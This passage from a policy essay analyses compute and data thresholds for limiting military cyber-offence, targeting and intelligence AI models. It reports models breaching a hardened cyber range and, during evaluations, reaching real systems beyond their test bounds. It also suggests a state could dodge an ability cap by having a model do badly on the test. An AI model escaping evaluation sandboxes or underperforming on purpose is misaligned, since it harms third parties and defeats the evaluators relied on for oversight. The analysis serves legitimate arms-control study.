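A numerical limit on data needs a unit, and a state can change its count in any of the obvious units without much changing the value of its data. It would want to lower its count to stay under a fixed limit, or to raise its initial count if the treaty set the limit as a percentage of what each state held at the start.

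| Unit | Ways to raise the count | Ways to lower the count |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled images | Cut large images into pieces; add rotated copies | Join many images into one |
| Hours of footage | Film empty roads; keep overlapping views | Delete dull stretches; keep one frame per second |
| Words of intercepted speech | Keep repeated calls and recorded announcements | Remove small talk; translate into a language that uses fewer words |

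A state can greatly change the number of images in a dataset without adding or removing any data. It can cut an aerial photograph of 10,000 by 10,000 pixels into 400 images of 500 by 500 pixels, or join the 400 back into one just as easily. Negotiators could count labelled objects instead, but that count can also vary, because an analyst can label a tank once or label its turret, gun and tracks separately.

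An hour of video at 30 frames per second contains 108,000 frames. Keeping one frame per second leaves 3,600, which would play back in two minutes at the original rate. A model that only has to recognise parked vehicles would probably lose little from this reduction. By contrast, 100 drones that each film for ten hours a day produce 365,000 hours of footage a year, but most of it may show nothing of interest.

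Words are no more reliable, because languages divide text into words differently. Turkish expresses "from our houses" in one word, *evlerimizden*. Written Chinese has no spaces between words, so the count depends on the program that splits up the text. Measuring audio in hours would avoid this problem, but a state could shorten its recordings by cutting out the silences. None of these units measures quality, and a thousand images labelled by experienced analysts may be more useful for training than a million labelled badly by a program.

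Counts of distinct things are harder to manipulate. The Justice Department's rule counts people and devices, so copying a record does not raise the total. Maiwald and colleagues trained on a database that keeps one representative from each group of similar proteins. A military limit could likewise count distinct speakers, vehicles or places. But a verifier would need the recordings to check whether two voices belonged to the same person, and a list of speakers would reveal whom the state was listening to.

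Negotiators would also have to choose between limiting the data a state holds and limiting the data it uses. Both versions of Evo 2 drew on a dataset of 8.8 trillion DNA letters, but the larger trained on almost four times as many tokens as the smaller, so only a limit on use would distinguish between them. Armed forces would probably accept a limit on use more readily, since they keep footage for many purposes besides training, but the verifier would have to find out what data went into each training run.

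## Applying a threshold to cyber-offence models

Besides its biological threshold, the 2023 US executive order had a clause on models that could help people attack computer networks. Section 4.2(c) required the Commerce Department to propose a rule for American cloud companies. If a foreign customer trained a large model with "potential capabilities that could be used in malicious cyber-enabled activity", the company would have to report the customer's identity and the training run.

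The order included a temporary test for such models, to apply until the Secretary of Commerce replaced it. According to the text in the Federal Register, a model met the test if its training took more than 10^26 operations and ran on a cluster in a single data centre that could perform 10^20 operations per second. Both numbers match the order's general thresholds for models and clusters. The test does not refer to security or to any particular kind of training data.

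A model had to meet both conditions, so this temporary test was harder to trigger than the general threshold. A cluster of 40,000 H100 chips stays below 10^20 operations per second even at its rated 8-bit speed. At realistic speeds, it could still train a model with 10^26 operations in about 72 days, and that model would not have met the temporary test.

The order set a threshold for biological models a thousand times lower than the general one, but no separate threshold for cyber-offence models. It does not explain why. One plausible explanation is that biological sequence models are a recognisable group, trained on unusual data and much smaller than chatbots, whereas the models that are good at attacking software are mostly the ones that are good at writing it. The order did treat the two fields alike in one respect, directing federal officials to write guidelines for reviewing government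 data whose release could help someone develop either biological weapons or "autonomous offensive cyber capabilities".

### The 2024 cloud proposal

In January 2024, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a rule for cloud companies, *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), which defines a cyber-capable model mainly by what it can do. To count, a model would have to be able to help with or automate any part of malicious cyber activity, such as finding software flaws, choosing targets, deceiving people or spreading disinformation. It would also have to meet the technical conditions of a dual-use foundation model or have other "technical parameters of concern".

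The bureau wrote that the technical conditions "may include" the compute used for a model's original training, but it did not propose a numerical threshold. It left the Secretary to set and update those conditions through published notices.

The missing number mattered because the description of abilities excludes few models. Almost any good chatbot can write a convincing false message. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Proposes Rule to Address Challenges of Artificial Intelligence* warned that the definition could cover every sufficiently large model. The rule was still a proposal in March 2025, according to AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*. Two months earlier, President Trump had revoked the order that called for its AI provisions.

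### The Zero Energy test

In December 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, published results from its hardest cyber range, a simulated computer network that a model tries to break into without human help. This range, Zero Energy, imitates the network of a fictional company doing sensitive commercial research. The institute had left a weak route into an earlier range for models to find. Its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) explains that Zero Energy has stronger security and no such route.

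Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that the institute spent five months designing, building and securing the range. It worked with the security firm SpecterOps, and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British agency for cyber defence, reviewed the design. Three OpenAI models then tried to break in:

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
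|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | | |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

GPT-6.2 Astra's quickest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Both figures are for running the finished model, and a limit on training does not restrict how a finished model is run.

Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) describes several ways the test conditions favoured the models. OpenAI's cyber safeguards were off. The network had automated defences but no security staff watching it, so the test does not show whether the models could have stayed unnoticed. The network was also smaller than most companies' and had no cloud systems or real users, which left fewer ways in but also less to search. A setup error gave the models more access at the start than the institute intended, although they had no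 login details. This makes the test weaker evidence that they can break in from outside. It affects the comparison between models less, because GPT-5.6 Sol presumably had the same extra access and still failed.

Progress in 2026 was fast. In April, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the AI Security Institute's easier, weakly defended cyber range. The institute reported that the model succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps.

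### Offensive skill without offensive training

All the models that did well in these tests are general-purpose models. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports the institute's view that offensive skill is increasingly a by-product of general improvements in programming and in working without supervision. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* says that Anthropic did not train Mythos Preview on security-related tasks. Any large sample of the web contains a lot of writing about security, so this claim is hard to take literally and more likely means that Anthropic did not deliberately give the model security exercises.

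The Zero Energy results do not show whether OpenAI gave the Astra models such exercises. They also do not show how offensive skill rises with training compute, because the institute compared finished commercial products that may differ in data and methods as well as in size. But if the by-product account is roughly right, a state could give up all security training and still get much of the skill by training a model to program better. That is a serious problem for a domain threshold, which is based on the assumption that a dangerous ability comes from an identifiable kind of training.

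### Specialised security models

Companies also train small models specifically for security work. The *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-Base-8B Technical Report* (2025) describes Foundation-Sec-8B, which Cisco, a maker of network equipment, built by giving further training to Meta's Llama 3.1. The base model has 8 billion parameters and learned from about 15 trillion tokens. Cisco added roughly 5 billion tokens of text about security. The formula C = 6 × N × D gives:

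Base model: 6 × (8 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 7.2 × 10^23 operations

Added training: 6 × (8 × 10^9) × (5 × 10^9) = 2.4 × 10^20 operations

The added training uses about one three-thousandth as much compute as the original training. Even with 20 times as much security text, it would use less than 1%. A single H100 could do the added training in a week, for about $170 at the chip prices used earlier. Whether the model exceeds a threshold of 10^23 operations depends almost entirely on whether the treaty counts the base model's compute.

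This small amount of training is enough for a model to roughly match or beat much larger ones on some tests. The *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-Reasoning-8B Technical Report* (2026) describes a later version that works through a problem before answering. That version scored 69.1% on multiple-choice questions about cyber threats, against 69.2% for a general Llama model with 70 billion parameters. On matching software flaws to their underlying causes, it scored 75.3%, against 68.4% for the larger Llama and 71.2% for OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, which has 15 times as many parameters.

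However, these tests measure what a security analyst knows, and a good score does not mean that a model can break into a system. Cisco's 2025 report lists security-related coding among the tasks still to add. So the best-documented specialised models seem better suited to answering defenders' questions than to carrying out attacks, while the models that defeated a hardened network are general-purpose.

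The leading laboratories released restricted or security-oriented models in 2026. *The AI cyber race* (2026) says that in May OpenAI widened access to GPT-5.5-Cyber, a version for vetted security professionals. Little is public about what extra training, if any, it received. Thesis9 describes a version of GPT-6.2 that refuses fewer security questions, which OpenAI reserves for approved users and continues to monitor. Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview itself to companies such as Apple and Microsoft and more than 40 other organisations.

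If refusals are the main difference between the public model and the security version, a limit on training compute would not distinguish them. Developers normally teach a model to refuse by training it further, so a version that refuses less may have had slightly less training than the public one. An armed force that commissioned an unrestricted copy of a commercial model might have no additional training to declare.

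### Three possible caps

A treaty could cap cyber-offence models by the share of security data in their training, by the number of computing operations used for practice attacks, or by what the finished models can do. In the table, "covered" means the cap would forbid the model.

| Cap on | Foundation-Sec-8B | GPT-6.2 Astra | An easy way around it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domain share of the latest training | Covered | Probably not covered | Mix in unrelated text |
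| Operations in cyber training environments | Not covered | Depends on unpublished details | Present the exercises as debugging |
| Measured ability | Not covered | Covered | Do badly on the test |

A cap on domain share would restrict the wrong model. It would forbid Foundation-Sec, which answers analysts' questions, and allow the model that broke into Zero Energy in all 12 attempts. Cisco could also get Foundation-Sec under the cap for about $170 by adding enough other text to bring the security text below half of the data.

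Counting the operations spent on security data, instead of their share of the total, would catch large general-purpose models but would not distinguish between them. A model trained with 10^26 operations spends 10^23 on security data if that data makes up only 0.1% of its training, and security advisories, textbooks and forum discussions are far more common on the web than raw protein sequences. If negotiators also counted program code, on the grounds that offensive skill depends on it, the cap would cover every sizeable programming assistant.

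The second cap would limit reinforcement learning in cyber training environments, rather than training on text. In these environments, a model practises on a simulated network or faulty software, and a program scores each attempt. A developer who builds thousands of them is clearly trying to teach the skill, and a verifier could recognise many of them by the scoring program. The operations can also be counted. Suppose each attempt uses a million tokens and the model learns from every attempt, at about 8 operations per parameter for each token. A model that uses 200 billion parameters would spend 1.6 × 10^18 operations per attempt and reach a cap of 10^23 operations after 62,500 attempts. A model with 8 billion parameters could make about 1.6 million attempts under the same cap.

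This threshold would restrain a state that wanted to give a large model a lot of practice at attacks, but it would miss what the model learned from ordinary programming exercises. The two kinds of training overlap, because finding and repairing a fault in a program teaches much of what an attacker needs. A developer could also train the model on made-up records of successful attacks written by another model. These would be plain text, so there would be no training environment to count.

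Tests use the same environments as training, so a treaty would have to exempt runs that only measure a model, or it would discourage safety testing. But a state could save the transcripts of exempt runs and train on them later, so the exemption would be safe only if a verifier could track the transcripts.

### Capping measured ability

The most direct cap would ignore how a model was trained. A company already uses something close to one. In its safety rules, OpenAI rates a model "Critical" for cyber-offence if it can do either of two things without human help:

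- find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems and write working code to exploit them
- plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target from start to finish, given only a general goal

The AI Security Institute says that its results support OpenAI's Critical rating for both Astra models. A cap at that level would cover both models however they acquired their cyber-offence skills, and would not cover Foundation-Sec. It would also ban a product that OpenAI put on the market in November 2026, so negotiators would be regulating general-purpose AI after all. OpenAI responds to a Critical rating with tighter safeguards and vetting of users, not a prohibition.

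Rivals could easily dispute the scores. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, a report by the security firm Irregular, gives the model's success rate on tasks involving real software and hardware as 63% at the easy level, 30% at medium and 39% at hard, with nothing solved at the highest level. The higher score on hard tasks than on medium ones suggests that the difficulty grading is uneven. If a treaty set the threshold at 35%, the model would fall below it on medium tasks and exceed it on hard ones.

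The score also depends on how hard the testers try. The AI Security Institute accepts that GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different instructions. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) argues that tests of a model alone understate the danger, which also depends on the model's tools, the software that directs it and its freedom to act. Booz Allen is a defence contractor and wants the United States to build up both cyber-offence and cyber-defence, so it has an interest in the threat looking large, but the institute also calls its own results a floor. A state under a cap would insist on testing its model with a small budget and few tools, while its rival would insist on more of both.

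Testing cyber-offence models also carries risks. Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, reports that over the summer of 2026 models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security evaluations, mostly by simple means such as reusing exposed passwords. An inspectorate that tested rival armed forces' best cyber models would need to isolate them better than those companies did. It would also be handling weapons, and a state that submitted its model honestly would show its rival exactly what the model could do.

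A fixed test would not last long either. The institute expected Zero Energy to remain difficult for some time, but models solved it at the first attempt. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, from the Washington policy institute IAPS, cites a British government assessment that cyber abilities are doubling every four months, where they previously doubled every eight. If that rate continued, a treaty that revised its test every two years would, by the end of each two-year cycle, be testing models 64 times as capable as those the test was designed for. An absolute pass mark would still be valid, but almost every new model would exceed it.

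### What a cap would cost defenders

People who repair software have a strong objection to any of these caps, because a model has to find a flaw before anyone can fix it. The 2023 order required reports on foreign training of cyber-capable models, but it also directed the Defense and Homeland Security departments to run pilot projects that used AI to find weaknesses in government systems and help fix them.

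By 2026 the benefits to defenders were large enough to count. Anthropic's *Defense at the pace threats now demand* says that Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, used Mythos Preview to ship 271 additional fixes in its April release, more than 20 times its monthly average. This is a product page and can be expected to feature favourable results, but other figures also suggest a benefit. Richard Horne, the head of the NCSC, said in November that large technology companies were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update and that Linux developers had patched more than a thousand in the previous month (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). The AI Security Institute spent two weeks searching a copy of its research platform with leading models, and found and fixed several real faults.

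Fixes only help once people install them, and attackers benefit from the same models. IAPS worries that AI will find flaws faster than organisations can repair them. David Chismon, a senior technologist at the NCSC, argued in September that defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can, and expected attacks to grow as automated defences struggled to keep up. At the time, software makers were issuing patches at record rates and nobody had seen a comparable rise in attacks. Two months later, Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reports that the NCSC had seen such a rise since September. The attackers were combining cheap open models with software that security firms had written to test their clients' defences, and exploited no new weaknesses.

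These figures support the defenders' objection to a cap on civilian training. A cap on new models would not take away the ones that the attackers in the NCSC's account already have, but it would deny better ones to Mozilla and the Linux developers. The objection is much weaker against a reporting threshold, which would allow the same fixes after some paperwork.

Offence and defence overlap less for some skills than for others. Finding flaws is useful to both sides, but avoiding detection inside someone else's network is mainly useful to an intruder, and Irregular tests the two skills separately. Negotiators could limit practice environments for evasion without limiting those for other skills. Security firms that stage mock attacks would still want an exception, since a client learns little from a test that its alarms catch at once, but that exception would be much smaller than one for everybody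 who repairs software.

### A cap on offensive units alone

Another reply to the defenders is that a treaty need not restrict civilians. Two states could agree to apply the cap only to the military and intelligence units that attack foreign networks, leaving browser makers, banks and the agencies that protect government systems free to train any model. This would remove most of the burden on defenders and, like other arms control, would restrict the armed forces rather than industry.

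A cyber-offence unit has little need to train a model, because it can use a commercial one or download an open one. Booz Allen recounts that in late 2025 Anthropic reported the first large espionage campaign conducted almost entirely by AI. The attackers used Anthropic's commercial model, so a limit on what they trained would not have stopped them.

The AI Security Institute estimated that open models lagged closed ones by 6 to 10 months on cyber tests in 2025, and it found smaller gaps early in 2026. It warned that this pattern might not hold for the jump in ability that began with Mythos Preview. If the 2025 lag did hold, an open model as capable as GPT-6.2 Astra would appear between about May and September 2027, and an offensive unit could then run it on its own chips without needing a company's permission.

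A limit that applied only to offensive units would also be easy to evade. Britain's NCSC, which helps organisations defend themselves, is part of GCHQ, an intelligence agency that spies on foreign communications. In a state with this structure, the defensive branch could lawfully train a model without any limit and then give the parameters to offensive colleagues in the same agency. The treaty would have to forbid the transfer as well as the training, and copying a file leaves far less evidence than running a data centre.

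An offensive unit has records that a commercial laboratory lacks: details of flaws it has kept secret, the code it wrote to exploit them, and logs of past operations. A cap on training with those records would restrict something the unit could not simply buy, without burdening civilian defenders. Compliance would be extremely hard to verify, because the training would need little compute and the unit already hides the records from everyone else. Training an 8-billion-parameter model on 5 billion tokens of these records would take 2.4 × 10^20 operations, or a week on one H100, the same as Cisco's model.

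## Applying a threshold to targeting and intelligence models

A cyber-offence model can learn most of what it needs from public text and code, but armed forces train targeting and intelligence models largely on material they collect themselves, such as drone footage, satellite images and intercepted calls. That data is easier to name in a treaty, but the training runs are often small, and those for targeting models are tiny.

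### Training a model to recognise targets

A targeting model for drones or satellites is usually a computer vision model, which finds objects in images. It learns from images in which people have drawn a box around each object of interest and labeled it, for example, as a "tank" or "truck". It can then mark similar objects in new images.

Maven, the best-known programme of this kind, began in 2017. The US Department of Defense said that year that Maven's software would pick out objects of interest in video and still images. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses satellite and aerial images, now runs the programme and says its vision algorithms rely heavily on labelled data. According to Breaking Defense's *Startup Enabled Intelligence nabs NGA's $708 million AI training contract*, the agency will pay one start-up as much as $708 million over at most seven years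 to label data for Maven and other programmes.

The computing is cheap by comparison. Suppose a model performs 2 × 10^11 operations to process one image, an assumed figure for a fairly large object-detection model. Learning from an image takes about three times as many operations as processing it, the same ratio as in the formula for language models. If the developer has a million images and goes through them 100 times, the total is:

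2 × 10^11 × 3 × 10^6 × 100 = 6 × 10^19 operations

This is about 1/1,700 of the 2023 biological threshold of 10^23. One H100 chip could finish the run in about 42 hours, assuming it sustains the 4 × 10^14 operations per second used earlier for language models. At a quarter of that speed, it would take a week. At the prices Heim and Koessler assume, the 42-hour run would cost about $42.

These assumptions could be badly wrong without changing the conclusion. A model that used ten times as many operations per image and learned from ten million images would take 6 × 10^21 operations to train, a seventeenth of the threshold. Eight H100s could train it in about 22 days. A model of that size might suit satellite images, which a data centre can process, but a small drone has to run its model on its own chip. At 30 images per second, even the smaller model needs 6 × 10^12 operations per second in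 flight.

CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* describes a Ukrainian industry that trains small models on small datasets, so that the models run on cheap chips and developers can retrain them quickly as the battlefield changes. Frequent retraining adds little compute. A company could train the million-image model from scratch every day for four and a half years before the total reached 10^23 operations.

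Negotiators could lower the threshold to 10^19 operations to cover more targeting and intelligence models. But a single H100 in an office could perform that many operations in seven hours, and neither satellite images nor electricity records would reveal it. The lower threshold would also cover many civilian vision models used to inspect factory parts, count livestock or steer cars.

The threshold would also fail Heim and Koessler's condition that only a few developers should be above it. CSIS describes Ukrainian companies building separate functions into small modules that fit many kinds of drone, as well as gun turrets on ground vehicles. Each module has a chip, software and sometimes a camera. Inspectors could not learn much by looking at the modules. Fujimoto and Benz recall that inspectors under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty could distinguish two missiles that looked the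 same from outside, because their warheads gave off different patterns of neutrons. No comparable measurement distinguishes a chip that holds a targeting model from one that holds only a navigation model.

### Ukraine's battlefield footage

In March 2026, Ukraine opened its combat footage to allies who want to train AI for drones. Reuters' *Ukraine opens battlefield data access to allies' AI models* (2026) quotes defence minister Mykhailo Fedorov as saying the data include "millions of annotated images" from tens of thousands of combat flights. DW reports that the archive holds more than two million hours of drone footage and grows by over five terabytes a day.

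At an assumed 30 frames per second, the two million hours of video contain about 2.2 × 10^11 frames. Training the model above on every frame once would take 1.3 × 10^23 operations, which exceeds the biological threshold. Much of that computation would be wasted, because neighbouring frames are almost identical. Sampling one frame per second leaves about seven billion frames, and a single pass over them takes 4.3 × 10^21 operations, about one twenty-third of the threshold. The labelled part of the archive is much smaller still, since Fedorov counts the annotated images in millions.

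Ukraine lets partners train on the videos but not take them away (Steckler and Winter-Levy, 2026, *Ukraine’s AI Gambit Shows Middle Powers How to Play a Weak Hand*). A centre in the defence ministry manages access and can change or withdraw it. Breaking Defense (2025) describes an earlier form of this arrangement, in which private companies put together their own datasets and trained their models on government computers. The companies took away only the finished model, encrypted so that Russian troops could not easily copy it from a captured drone.

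Ukraine's system is close to the secure environment that Bloomfield and colleagues propose for dangerous virus data, except that they would keep the most hazardous models inside. It suggests that a government can let outsiders train on sensitive data without handing the data over. The ministry is also well placed to record who trained which model on which images, and it could set conditions for access, such as refusing anyone who wants to build a drone that selects people without human approval. But Ukraine set up the system to get better autonomous weapons sooner. It would need another way to limit its own training, and the system doesn't let Russia see what Ukraine trains.

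Steckler and Winter-Levy also give reasons to think that data limits targeting programmes more than compute does. American warships produce about 150 terabytes of raw sensor data a day, but the navy captures only a minuscule part of it and cannot train models on the rest. The United States and Israel have their own combat data, mostly from overhead surveillance and from fighting weaker opponents, but Steckler and Winter-Levy think it cannot replace data from a large-scale conventional war with heavy drone use. They consider synthetic data inadequate for now, though it is improving rapidly.

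They add that battlefield data loses value as the fighting changes. This weakens one objection to limiting only new data, that the state with the larger archive would keep its advantage. If footage from 2023 is of little use for recognising the vehicles and decoys of 2027, the advantage shrinks each year. But the states at war have the most useful new data and are the least likely to accept a limit.

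### A language model trained on intercepted calls

The best-documented intelligence model is a language model that Unit 8200, Israel's electronic intelligence unit, was training on intercepted Palestinian communications. +972 Magazine, the Hebrew-language outlet Local Call and the Guardian published a joint investigation of it in March 2025. +972 Magazine's *Israel developing ChatGPT-like tool that weaponizes surveillance of Palestinians* cites three Israeli security sources who confirmed that the model existed. Training was still under way in the second half of 2024. The Guardian's account, which the Irish Examiner ran as *Israeli military creating ChatGPT-like tool using vast collection of Palestinian surveillance data*, mentions text messages as well as phone calls.

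The unit had first tried to use a commercial model, but OpenAI refused it direct access and would not allow the model to run on the unit's offline system. The models available at the time handled formal Arabic but not the spoken dialects people use on the telephone. After the war in Gaza began in October 2023, specialists from technology companies joined the project as reservists.

One source told +972 Magazine that the training data came to 100 billion words of Arabic, obtained partly through surveillance. That is about 18,000 words, or two hours of speech, for each of the roughly 5.5 million Palestinians in the occupied territories, although some of the text must have come from elsewhere. The project's head said in a public lecture that the aim was to collect all the Arabic data the Israeli state had ever had.

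The investigation does not give the number of parameters, so any estimate of the compute needs an assumption. For a model with 7 billion parameters and one token per word, the formula gives:

6 × (7 × 10^9) × 10^11 = 4.2 × 10^21 operations

Arabic words often take more than one token. At two tokens per word, training would take 8.4 × 10^21 operations, about a twelfth of the biological threshold of 10^23, and 256 H100s could finish in less than a day. The model would need roughly 80 to 170 billion parameters to reach the threshold in a single pass over this data.

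Coverage would be less clear if Unit 8200 had adapted an open model. The Llama model that Cisco used was above the threshold before Cisco adapted it, so coverage would again depend on whether the treaty counted the base model's compute.

Data seems to have been the real constraint here. A source explained that almost no transcripts of spoken Arabic exist online, too few to train such a model, so dull calls were valuable, such as someone telling a friend to come outside because they were waiting by the school. A limit that sorted data by sensitivity, as the biosecurity levels do, would probably put that call in the lowest tier. It would then miss most of the dataset's value, which came from having millions of such calls.

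It is also doubtful that the harm from intelligence models rises with compute. Unit 8200 already had smaller language models that transcribed, translated and sorted calls and searched them for keywords. According to +972 Magazine's sources, these models helped the army find people who expressed anger at the occupation and, together with mass surveillance, led to many more arrests. The sources were less worried about the models' accuracy than about the number of people the army could now arrest on a vague suspicion. The army did not answer specific questions but said it used technology in a "rigorous process led by professionals".

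Lavender is a more extreme case. Earlier investigations by +972 Magazine and Local Call described it as a program that listed tens of thousands of Palestinians as suspected militants because they shared characteristics with known members of armed groups. The army bombed many of them, usually at home with their families, although it knew the program was wrong about 10% of the time. A program that sorts people by such characteristics can be very small. By the formula, a hypothetical but plausible model with a million parameters, trained with 100 passes over the records of a million people, would require 6 × 10^14 operations. An H100 could perform these in about two seconds, so no compute threshold could distinguish the training from ordinary office work.

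### Commercial models on classified networks

The American armed forces increasingly rely on general-purpose models from commercial developers. In July 2025, the Pentagon signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Citing the contract documents, Biddle (2026) reports in *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* that the companies agreed to build prototypes for uses including combat, automated decisions and military intelligence. The prototypes became the basis of the AI tools now on classified networks. Martin (2026), in *Pentagon inks deals with AI giants, but not Anthropic*, describes the Pentagon's May 2026 agreements with seven companies to put their systems on those networks.

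The Pentagon has also shown that it can replace one base model with another fairly quickly. Anthropic wanted its contract to restrict the use of its models for mass surveillance of US citizens and for fully autonomous lethal weapons. The Pentagon insisted on "all lawful purposes" and designated the company a supply chain risk. The two are now in court. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of research and engineering, said that about 90% of the classified work had moved to other companies' models by September, and that all of Maven's had moved months earlier (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). Maven's users now work with versions of ChatGPT and Grok.

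Until 2026, these models could read classified documents but could not be trained on them, according to The Decoder. Reading a document adds its text to the prompt without changing the model's parameters, so it adds nothing to the training compute. The US military has analysed targets in Iran this way. This is a serious gap in a training threshold, because a state can use a general-purpose model to analyse its intercepts without any military-specific training that a treaty could count.

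The Pentagon wants AI companies to train separate military versions of their models on classified information, according to an MIT Technology Review report cited in Engadget's *The Defense Department reportedly plans to train AI models*. The Decoder adds that the training would take place in secure environments, the Pentagon would keep ownership of the data, and company staff would need security clearance to see it. The department intends to test the idea on unclassified data first.

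A rough estimate shows how such training would compare with the thresholds. Suppose the commercial model took 10^26 operations to train and uses 200 billion parameters for each token. The Pentagon trains it further on 10 billion tokens, equivalent to about 7.5 million reports of a thousand words each:

6 × (2 × 10^11) × 10^10 = 1.2 × 10^22 operations

The adaptation is about one eight-thousandth the size of the original training. A general cap of, for example, 10^25 operations would cover the base model and all its civilian uses. A domain cap would have to apply to the adaptation to restrict only the military part. A limit of 10^23 operations would allow training on 83 billion tokens of secret reports.

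A lower cap on the adaptation might work in principle, since few agencies have billions of words of intelligence to train on, but inspectors would still need physical access to the computers. Constantin (2026), in *CoreWeave & Leidos are building a classified AI cloud for US spies*, reports that CoreWeave, which rents AI chips to leading laboratories, will install its systems inside the sealed facilities where American agencies keep classified intelligence. Constantin describes clearance, not the supply of chips, as the constraint on this work. An inspector from a rival state would struggle to get that clearance.

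How much a cap would achieve depends on how much adaptation improves the model, and the public evidence is mixed. Steckler and Winter-Levy think there is a real gap between the models' training and their use, because armed forces increasingly rank targets with large language models that were trained mainly on the open internet, not on combat data. But Michael says that Maven's users like the newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" than Anthropic's model. He has an interest in saying so during a lawsuit, but the quick change of supplier suggests that much of the value comes from the general model and from the software and data around it. If so, a state could easily accept a cap on adaptation, and the cap would restrain it very little.

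Some military versions may differ from the public ones mainly in how often they refuse requests. Biddle (2026), in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*, found a contract document in which the Pentagon asked OpenAI for "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI and the Pentagon deny that they agreed to this and call the document a draft, although a government lawyer had at first confirmed that it was the signed version. As with the cyber models, such a change need not take much compute.

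Much military use of AI is also harmless for the purposes of a treaty. Fortune (2026) notes that most military work is unclassified and includes much routine paperwork in personnel, logistics and contracting. The version of ChatGPT for sensitive but unclassified material does not use that data for training. A rule that covered every model with a military customer would produce many declarations about such systems.

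### Models that combine many sensors or plan campaigns

A cap makes more sense for large models that combine data from many sensors or plan whole military campaigns. These models would probably need more compute than a drone's vision model, only a few states could build them, and a mistake could affect a whole war. They also have less civilian use than a programming assistant or a chatbot.

The United States is working towards something of this kind through Joint All-Domain Command and Control (JADC2), a strategy to link sensors and forces on land, at sea, in the air, in space and in cyberspace. Fujimoto and Benz describe its three parts as "sense", "make sense" and "act". AI belongs mainly in the second, where it organises and analyses incoming information so that commanders can decide faster. One of the strategy's five lines of effort would connect it to nuclear command and control. Defence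 contractors have also built AI systems that automatically assign tasks to drones and propose sequences of steps for attacking a target.

The training scale of the commercial models inside such systems is easier to find in public sources than that of models a ministry trains itself. An estimate for a purpose-built model can start from the size of a real archive. Suppose a state has two million hours of video, as much as Ukraine, and converts one frame per second into 256 tokens. This would give 1.8 trillion tokens. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on them once would take about 1.1 × 10^24 operations. The table compares this with the earlier estimates, using the same chip speed and prices.

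| Training run | Assumed size | Operations | Multiple of 10^23 | Time on one H100 | Chip rental |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision model for targeting | 1 million images, 100 passes | 6 × 10^19 | 0.0006 | 42 hours | $42 |
| Language model trained on intercepts | 7 billion parameters, 200 billion tokens | 8.4 × 10^21 | 0.08 | 8 months | $5,900 |
| Commercial model adapted to secret reports | 200 billion parameters, 10 billion added tokens | 1.2 × 10^22 (added training only) | 0.12 | 11 months | $8,400 |
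| Model combining video and other sensor data | 100 billion parameters, 1.8 trillion tokens | 1.1 × 10^24 | 11 | 88 years | $770,000 |

Only the last of these exceeds the biological threshold. A thousand H100s could train it in about a month, and satellites would probably not identify the site, which would draw roughly a megawatt. A verifier would be more likely to detect the training of a model ten or a hundred times larger. At that scale, though, a general cap such as the 10^24 limit in Scher and colleagues' draft would already apply, and a domain cap would help mainly by leaving large civilian models unrestricted. That would require the verifier to establish which large models were civilian.

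Armed forces may combine several models instead of training one large one. JADC2 is a plan for connecting systems, and several contractors are developing parts of it. A state could use small vision models to find vehicles, other small models to process radar and radio signals, and a commercial language model to combine their reports and suggest a plan. Each small model would stay far below the threshold, and the language model might need no military training. Breaking Defense attributes Ukraine's success partly to building many small, specialised systems instead of a few very large projects, and says the American defence sector is starting to learn from that approach. A cap on large military models would give armed forces another reason to use small, specialised systems.

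Reinforcement learning on simulated wars might be easier to limit. As with practice cyberattacks, training a large planning model could reach 10^23 operations after about 62,500 simulated campaigns. Real campaigns are rare, so a developer might well want that much practice. A verifier with access to the simulator would also recognise it more easily than an exercise in finding software flaws. However, commercial war games would look similar, and a state could train a model on those instead.

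Governments would be reluctant to give up such models. In a 2024 proposal in the Federal Register, the Commerce Department expected large models to help satellites, cameras and radar respond to unexpected signals, and argued that American defence firms had to adopt them because other countries were doing so. A model that combined data from more sensors might also prevent some mistakes, for example by recognising a false alarm from one radar. But the department also warned that products containing these models could behave unpredictably and cause accidents where the margin for error was small. Both arguments apply to nuclear warning, and the harm an error could cause there is a good reason for rivals to discuss large military models first.

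Fujimoto and Benz suspect that it may be too early for AI arms control, since countries are still working out what they want from the technology. They see more immediate promise in confidence-building measures, which reduce risk through openness and cooperation instead of agreed limits. A reporting threshold would fit that approach better than a cap. Two states could tell each other about any training run above 10^24 operations for a model meant to direct forces or plan campaigns. Each would learn something about the other's largest projects, but nothing about the small models that guide drones or pick names from a list.

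## Declaring training data, and how a state could misreport it

A reporting threshold works only if each state sends the other a declaration containing statements that a verifier could find to be false. For a domain threshold, a useful declaration would give at least:

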